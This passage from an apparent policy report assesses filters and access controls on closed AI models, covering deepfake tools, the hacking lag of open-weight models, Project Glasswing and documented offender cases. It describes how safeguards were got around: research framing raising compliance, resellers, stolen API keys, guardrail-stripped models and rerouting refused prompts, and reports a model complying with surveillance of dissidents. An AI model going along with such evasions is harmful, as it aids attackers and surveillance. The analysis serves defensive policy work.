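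Even skilled users like convenience. Grok accounted for 13% of the mentions of image models in these threads, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, although anyone there could have used an unrestricted model.

But some casual users go on to make images themselves. The researchers could follow only the few 4chan users who posted under a name. Of the 172 who shared images they had generated, 71 had first used the forum for something else, such as chatting, and 40 of those 71 had been in contact with people who taught others how to use the tools. A refusal may push a few people into learning a skill they will keep. Those few could each do more harm than the many who gave up, because they can then make images for others.

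Nudify apps serve people who don't want to learn to make sexual deepfakes themselves. On six Reddit communities devoted to AI-made sexual content, nearly 5% of posts and comments mentioned one, compared with 0.1% of the 4chan posts. Two-thirds of the Reddit posts that mentioned an app contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits. Mentions of the most-mentioned app dwindled after it gave itself the right to cancel those rewards in October 2025. That doesn't prove that people used it less, and more than a quarter of the promoters advertised several apps, so some could have switched to promoting another. But the drop suggests that these companies depend on advertising and payments, while a downloaded model doesn't. An app store or a payment company can therefore make an app harder to reach even if nobody can recall the model it runs on.

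Free demonstrations can make an open-weight model easy to use. Hugging Face lets people put a model on a web page where anyone can try it without installing anything. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the nine models behind the site's most prominent image-editing pages with one plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

They also set up a decoy page that collected requests but never produced an image. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Nothing on the page advertised it for sexual use, but 73% of the submissions were sexual, and most of those sought to undress somebody. About one in 15 targeted a minor. Some people may have tried several times when no picture appeared, so the submissions probably came from fewer than 1,081 people.

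People sent photos to that page even though they could in principle have downloaded a model and run it privately, without showing a stranger what they wanted. Only 3% of the pages that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced, so Hugging Face and the pages' creators hadn't yet tried even a basic filter on most of them.

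## How long closed AI models stay ahead of open-weight ones

Open tools for making sexual deepfakes are already good enough for the people who seek them out, so a filter on a chatbot mainly makes abuse less convenient. For hacking, though, the best closed models can do things that no downloadable model can do yet. Until downloadable models catch up, a filter may stop even an attacker who is willing to take a weekend to install one. How much this helps depends on how long the lead lasts and what defenders do with the time.

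### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released with open weights in June 2026, scored 51. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

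By then, however, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The lag shows how long ago closed models had the ability that open-weight models have now. Nobody can measure how long open-weight models will take to reach 60 until one of them does. Past lags predict that time fairly well while closed models improve steadily, but poorly after a sudden jump.

### AISI's hacking tests

In July 2026 AISI published a detailed comparison of closed and open-weight models at hacking, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 as needing one to three years of experience, 19 as needing three to ten years, and eight as needing more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each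 task.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep up a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for hacking even when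 it was new.

The estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from these results. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shrunk, but the newer estimate is based on only two models. AISI also considers the simulated attack weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has few such simulations.

The open-weight models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was far wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28.

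An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs don't help if the model can never get past a certain step, but they help a lot if it occasionally succeeds. Comparing average scores can therefore make a cheap model look less dangerous than it is.

### Other estimates

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 separately. It found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI has its own indexes of overall ability and hacking. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026.

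| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | Best models from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
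| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Best models in September 2026 | About 7 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the closed models in hacking than overall, whereas Epoch AI's figures show open-weight models further behind in hacking. Epoch AI had put the average lag in overall ability at three months in October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly by its measure but shrunk by AISI's. A difference of a month or two probably means little. Defenders can expect open-weight models to lag by roughly half a year in hacking, but they can't count on that.

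### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, into a working attack. Models get partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models completed the attack, meaning they could run any code they chose, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

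In AISI's simulated network attack, the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 got less than 60% as far as the American models, and that percentage understates the gap because the later steps, as TechInformed points out, take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. If the true chance is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. One success in ten runs is weak evidence, though, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed attempts have no consequences. The assessment concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended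 company networks by itself once somebody had given it access.

The length of the lag depends on the threshold. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and reported in May that it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Kimi K3 completed one of them, once, just over three months after the announcement. If the threshold is completing the attack reliably, the lag was longer and had not yet ended.

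The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison shows what these models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks at the first prompt for a user without special access. They blocked 46 for security staff approved for defensive work and none for staff approved to carry out test attacks, for whom the model completed 34. If the safeguards work this well against real attackers, someone who can't pass the vetting may already get more help from a weaker open-weight model. But the safeguards still keep the closed model's extra ability from them until an open-weight model catches up.

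Filters on closed models may also slow open-weight models' progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training Kimi K3 on its answers. If he is right, Moonshot would have had few answers about advanced hacking to copy, because Anthropic's filter blocks those requests. That would explain why Kimi K3 is much closer to the American models on general tests than on hacking. It would also mean that a control at the interface had limited the abilities of a freely available model.

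This is only a theory about an unproven accusation. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark instead suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to well-known tests, which would inflate its general scores. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

AISI planned to run its July tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but it doesn't seem to have published a lag in months for the model. The joint assessment still called its results preliminary when the agencies updated it on 12 August. Epoch AI's October figure is the best later evidence. Counting back six or seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, so even that model had probably not reached the level of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so most people who want to use it will need a hosting company.

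### Biology

In biology the lag may be much shorter. Zhang describes a test that OpenAI ran before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It covered practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological threats. gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best open-weight and closed models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If scores can't go much higher than that, the test may fail to detect a real difference between open-weight and closed models.

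There is no good estimate in months for biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does give some idea of what is at stake. Closed models began to write workable laboratory protocols in late 2024. People without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. Even with a lag of a full year, open-weight models would have had the protocol-writing ability since late 2025. (Writing a feasible plan is a long way from carrying it out.)

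CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, and someone who runs the model privately can remove the refusals anyway. For the level of help GLM-5.2 can give, a filter on a closed model has probably already lost most of the advantage it got from that model's lead. The filter still has an advantage for whatever only newer closed models can do.

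### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple formula:

Performance = f(h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training, h gives the number of calculations this money buys, and f gives the performance those calculations produce. Cheaper chips improve h, and better training methods improve f.

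Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months. At those rates, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million to match two years later. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more developers can afford the same ability. But a developer who still spends $100 million gets a much better model than before, which they call the performance effect. The biggest developers have also kept raising their spending, so they can stay ahead, or even extend their lead, while each ability becomes cheaper to match.

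Closed models lose their advantage once better performance brings no further practical benefit, because open-weight models then catch up. Something like this may be happening with basic laboratory advice.

The formula is about who can afford to train a model, but once one company publishes its weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it. The lag depends heavily on what a few companies, such as Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, decide to release. It could suddenly grow if they stopped publishing their best models, or shrink if a frontier company started publishing its own.

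Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that, because of the same trend, nonproliferation can't work for long. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed it as a way to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. But terrorists need only a fixed ability, such as help with attacking a power grid, rather than the newest model, and that ability takes steadily less computing power until it runs on a gaming computer. A government that still wanted to control it would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

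Many supporters of open-weight models end their argument there, but Toner thinks the danger is real and needs another answer. She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between learning that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Better forecasting can start the buffer earlier, and interface controls and delayed publication can delay its end. If tests three months before a model's release show what it can do, and open-weight models match it five months after release, defenders have eight months to prepare instead of five.

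Toner therefore supports interface controls as a temporary measure but opposes relying on them permanently. She admits that the buffer may be too short. It could also end without any new release if someone found a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

Preparing for open-weight models to catch up doesn't have to involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has already spread to a given extent. Unlike a filter, adaptation also protects against attackers who never use a closed model.

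### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to use the buffer in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access would go instead to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

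About 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That brought the total with access to roughly 200, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic thought would probably need such tools. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

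It makes sense to start with organisations whose software many others use, since fixing a browser protects everyone who installs the update. But that does little to protect a small hospital with a badly configured network.

Anthropic later found a way to help more defenders without giving them the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask it to write an attack. This is also an interface control, and probably harder to get around than a filter on free conversation.

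### What they repaired

By the day of the announcement, developers had fixed some old and serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that could be used to crash any computer running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had also fixed several Linux flaws that the model had combined to take full control of a machine.

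The large partners found many more. In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Hacker News reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July. Anthropic hasn't said how many of those the partners have fixed.

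More is known about open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May, Mythos Preview had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

Progress since then looks poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used Anthropic's public records to count 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which only 217 (under 0.6%) were marked as fixed. Most of those findings, however, had never reached a maintainer. Figures in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) imply that maintainers had received about 5,100 valid reports and fixed about 4% of them. The records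 also leave out the partners' own products, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws.

Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. At that rate, fixing the flaws already reported would take almost 50 years. The records probably miss many repairs, since Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Even if the true number of repairs is several times higher, the open-source part of the project has made little use of the time before open-weight models catch up, which may be only about half a year.

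### Why repairs take longer than a few months

A model can find flaws much faster than people can check them. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. Several maintainers had already asked it to slow down in the spring because they couldn't keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a generally available model.

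Anthropic has started sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who ask for them. This removes one queue but leaves the checking to people who are already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and had looked into 34 by early November. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, and he hadn't yet decided on the other nine.

A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has changed its own code, whether or not users have installed the fix. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. A fix exists, but devices still need the update, and some old ones will probably never get it.

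It is hard to tell whether the restricted release prevented attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, as the project intended. Nobody has a comparison that could distinguish between these explanations.

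In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details. If he is right, attackers could have found the same flaws with models that were already public, and restricting Mythos Preview achieved less than Anthropic says. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview is better at carrying out attacks, which AISI tested independently. The restriction therefore probably delayed finished attacks more than it delayed the discovery of flaws.

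### Harms that nobody can patch

The owner of a program can fix a flaw once and copy the fix to every machine, but biology has no equivalent. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

Toner therefore mostly suggests other measures for biology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing treatments that work against many viruses. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these as a sketch. Companies could perhaps start screening more orders within months, but building factories and developing broad treatments takes years. Half a year's notice helps with these slower projects mainly if it persuades governments to start them. Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already started when OpenAI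 wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. Waiting for a precise measurement of the lag would therefore waste some of that buffer.

Other harms don't depend on a flaw that can be repaired. A woman can't update her photographs so that they stop working in a deepfake tool. If a new tool would harm 1,000 people a month, keeping it out of reach for five months spares 5,000 people, which is well worth doing. But unless somebody uses the time to prepare, the tool will harm as many people in the sixth month as it would have in the first.

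Some hacking works even when every program on the network is up to date, because an employee can still give away a password. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity to log in and keeping detailed logs. A small hospital can adopt these without access to Mythos, and they stay useful when attackers get a better model.

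Programmers also write new software flaws every day, and The Hacker News cites research showing that repairs written by AI can introduce more. Each stronger closed model will probably find flaws that the previous one missed. Defenders then get another window, but they start it with a longer backlog if they haven't become faster at checking and repairing.

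## Which AI models offenders use and what providers can see

A filter on a closed model can stop only people who try to use that model. Many offenders used closed models in the cases that companies and courts made public in 2025 and 2026, including spies and organised criminals who probably had the skills to run something else. So s in the formula (the share of harm that passes through the controlled route) is above zero. It would be zero if every serious offender ran an open-weight model, however far ahead the closed models were. The cases can't show what share of offenders used closed models.

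### Hackers, spies and scammers

Most of the known cases were reported by AI companies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds misuse through detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public information. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking. About two-thirds had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

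Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents rebuild their malware whenever security software recognised it. Microsoft had already reported on one of the techniques, which targeted people through hotel wifi, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of them. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

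OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar cases, including Cambodian romance scammers who targeted Indonesian men. Some of the scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

Both companies banned the accounts they found. In a few cases they also learned something about what happened next:

| Offender | Models used | What the company did | Result |
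|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant building a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Claude to design it, local models to run it | Banned the account | The system kept running |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement, planning a smear campaign against a Japanese politician | ChatGPT | Refused to help, later banned the account | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |
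| Operator of an AI platform for virologists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve | Claude and a competitor's model | Blocked the dangerous requests, banned the accounts | The operator was back within days |
| Researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals | Two of Claude's weakest models | Blocked such work on stronger models, banned the account | The researcher got mostly clerical help |
| Group in Yemen developing guided rockets | Claude | Blocked many requests, banned the accounts | The group still had simulation software that works without Claude |

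### Plots and attacks

Police and court cases mostly concern a different kind of offender, often someone acting alone. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that investigators found the person behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT for guidance on explosives. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* cites Finnish court records showing that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing.

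The London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tracks such cases. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 by mid-2026, involving at least 11 AI tools and over 70 deaths. AI helped with a plot or an attack in these cases, but the people who died might have died anyway. The totals also don't separate closed models from open-weight ones.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) draws on the pair's own database and reports that attackers were turning to "freely available AI products" to learn about explosives, picture the planned attack and refine their tactics. ChatGPT is also free to use, so this doesn't mean that the attackers had downloaded open-weight models.

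The Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada in February 2026 shows that detection can achieve little by itself. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that OpenAI did not contact the local police although its safety team had recommended it. The website AI Productivity reports that staff had flagged and banned the suspect's account months before the shooting, in which eight people died. If so, the monitoring worked and the ban cut off the account, but neither prevented the shooting. A company that reported every worrying conversation to the police would also report novelists and angry teenagers, so it has to decide how serious a threat must be before reporting it.

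### Why the record is full of closed models

Because nobody has logs from the models that people run at home, closed models look more popular with offenders than they are. Suppose 1,000 offenders use closed models and another 1,000 run open-weight models privately. If somebody discovers 20% of the closed-model users and 1% of the others, the public record will contain 200 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open-weight ones. It will look as if about 95% of offenders use closed models, when only half do.

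Company reports have other biases. Anthropic says it picked its cases because they were notable and new, rather than typical. Counts of banned accounts can overstate the number of offenders, since one offender may have many accounts; two linked Iranian surveillance units had 16.

Police cases are probably less biased, because a seized computer can contain a downloaded model as well as a browsing history. The attackers in Las Vegas, Finland and Tumbler Ridge all reportedly used ChatGPT, which fits the idea that lone attackers use whatever is popular. But three cases that made the news are a small sample, and detectives may not recognise a local model or ask about one.

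By contrast, Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators can study this material when they find it, regardless of who made the model. An attacker who uses a local model to plan a stabbing may leave no similar evidence.

Providers of closed models sometimes see evidence that offenders use open-weight models, because some offenders use both. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help editing reports which said that police teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. A Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned had used Claude to write targeting software and connected it to a self-hosted model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that offenders increasingly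 used several models, so each company may see only part of an operation.

Even offenders may not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's Kimi was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance, but the footage was going to an American company. Anthropic also found a criminal group selling cheap access to "Claude" that actually connected buyers to a different model. An investigator who relies on a suspect's account could therefore record the wrong model.

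The value of s is unknown, and it surely differs between crimes. It seems to be low for AI-generated child abuse images and could be high for lone attackers. For state hackers, we know only that many use closed models at least some of the time. Even that is a problem for the strongest sceptical argument, which assumes that capable offenders will go straight to a private copy.

### What a ban achieves

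How much a ban helps depends on what the offender needs the model for. The dating app studio used Claude continuously, for about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, so losing its accounts would stop the fake profiles from replying until the studio found a replacement. The Malian consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Once the design was finished, the system ran on local models and the ban could only interfere with further development, so a provider has to notice that kind of project early to stop it.

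Companies don't always notice misuse early. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators. By then the operation was broadcasting daily on a local radio station. In another case, a Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and Anthropic admits that the model complied in many sessions without anyone intervening.

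The virology platform is the clearest example of displacement. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked the platform's requests for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and changed the platform to send prompts Claude would refuse to a more permissive model. For these users, d in the formula may have been close to 1. Anthropic doesn't claim that the users meant to hurt anyone, and such research can also help with vaccines, so the potential harm is hard to estimate.

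The bird flu case went better. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but filters on the stronger models restricted the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for this work. Anthropic thinks these models helped mainly with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have. The filters therefore lowered r, the harm per use on the new route. However, this is Anthropic's assessment of its own filters, and the researcher may also have used other companies' models.

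A refusal can also look more effective than it was. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. When OpenAI searched for the campaign online, it found YouTube videos with no more than four views and a meme with 108. But the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal, so the refusal contributed to its failure only if ChatGPT would have made it much better. Most influence operations that Anthropic found had also attracted little or no genuine interest. For influence operations, b and d may matter less than how little harm there was to prevent.

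Monitoring may do more good through the findings that companies share with governments and one another. Anthropic also informed victims of a large data theft. Nobody can warn the victims of an attack planned on a private copy of a model unless the attacker leaves some other trace.

### How readily models help would-be terrorists

It would be clear what interface controls add if closed models refused harmful requests and open-weight ones didn't. Tech Against Terrorism tested whether this was the case in a pilot published in July 2026, using nearly 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses on 27 leading models. Each request came in several versions, which stated an intention to cause harm, gave no purpose, or claimed to be for research.

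The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal or warning but then gave the information. The testers judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a competent person could have found through web searches in a similar time.

Models complied with 17% of requests that came with an openly harmful purpose and 42% of those supposedly for research, although the technical content was identical. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Developers had apparently trained the models hardest on the most obvious questions.

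Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed "was not the dividing line" between safer and less safe models. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, both ranked among the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two lowest-ranked ordinary models came from the French company Mistral. Two open-weight models did worse, complying with 89% and 100% of requests, because someone had deliberately removed their guardrails.

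This finding concerns models as their developers released them, so it is a good guide to what happens when an impulsive person types a question into the most convenient chatbot. For that person, the choice of developer may matter more than whether the weights are public. But people can download versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed, and nobody can do that with Claude unless its weights leak. The difference between open and closed models therefore matters a great deal for someone willing to look for such a version.

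The comparison also covers 23 open-weight models but only four closed ones, too few to show much about closed models in general. Each model got only three or four prompts for each of the 26 types of misuse, so its score on any one type means little. The prompts were all in English, and the testers asked each question once without following up. Tech Against Terrorism therefore regards its figures as a minimum. That seems right for a persistent user, but a small model without guardrails may answer every prompt and get much of it wrong, and the pilot couldn't measure whether the answers would have helped anyone carry out an attack.

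Other tests also found large differences between services. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten popular chatbots with questions about planning violence and found that eight helped. Claude refused 68% of the time and Snapchat's My AI 54%, according to SOFX. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as those of the other. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested. An average for "closed models" hides these differences, and a weak filter on one popular chatbot can offset some of the benefit of a strict filter on another.

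### Location and identity checks

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and in 2025 it also barred Chinese-controlled companies based elsewhere. People often get around these rules. The rocket developers in Yemen, a Russian team designing attack drones and several Chinese security offices all used Claude. Many people in unsupported countries buy access from resellers, and a single reseller may have dozens of customers. Companies can also evade the ownership rule by hiding who owns them. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

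The location rules also exclude many people who aren't doing anything dangerous. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with state institutions in hostile countries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. If the location rules had worked perfectly, they would have stopped all 35.

People who get around Anthropic's access rules may end up worse off than if Anthropic had let them in. Some resellers save customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training data, and others steal login details. A scientist who only wants help with statistics could have unpublished results exposed this way.

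Identity checks are more precise than blocking whole countries, since a company can apply them to suspicious users. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. The report gives no figures for how many people pass, give up or come back under another name. Criminals can also obtain accounts that have already passed a check. One group that Anthropic investigated was stockpiling verified accounts on crypto exchanges and online marketplaces.

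Checking an account holder's identity doesn't help if somebody else is using the account. The activist who targeted European parties worked for a month using only stolen API keys, which are passwords that let a customer's software use Claude. The keys belonged to real customers, so an identity check on those customers would have found nothing wrong. The customers paid for the attacks and could initially have been blamed for them.

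### Verified access for researchers

Anthropic thinks that filters in biology need to be combined with identity checks, because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme. Two researchers in unsupported countries used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers but also to new poisons. The filter let most of it through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. A filter strict enough to stop these projects would also have stopped a lot of medical research.

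Anthropic concludes that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biology abilities. A company would check each user's identity and workplace, allow questions that it blocks for the public, and keep enough data to notice misuse. Claude already refuses fewer requests from approved security staff under a similar arrangement.

This could be a clear improvement for a virologist at a well-known university, but an independent researcher, or one at a small institute the company has never heard of, may have trouble getting approved. Keeping data also conflicts with services that promise not to store any conversations, like the one the virology platform had used. These services protect a drug company's secrets but leave the provider with little to examine when something goes wrong.

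An affiliation doesn't prove good intentions either. The chikungunya application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic points out that thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought their research was basic or defensive. They could have passed an identity check and answered every question truthfully.

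Verified access seems to work better when the list of users is short. A provider can watch a few hundred approved organisations much more easily than hundreds of millions of customers. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get hold of an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic also hasn't seen anyone try to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use.

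### Fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude

Most leaks in an access control let through one harmful user at a time. Distillation can do more lasting damage, because the copied abilities may end up in a model that anyone can download. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this covertly in 2026 and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
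| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
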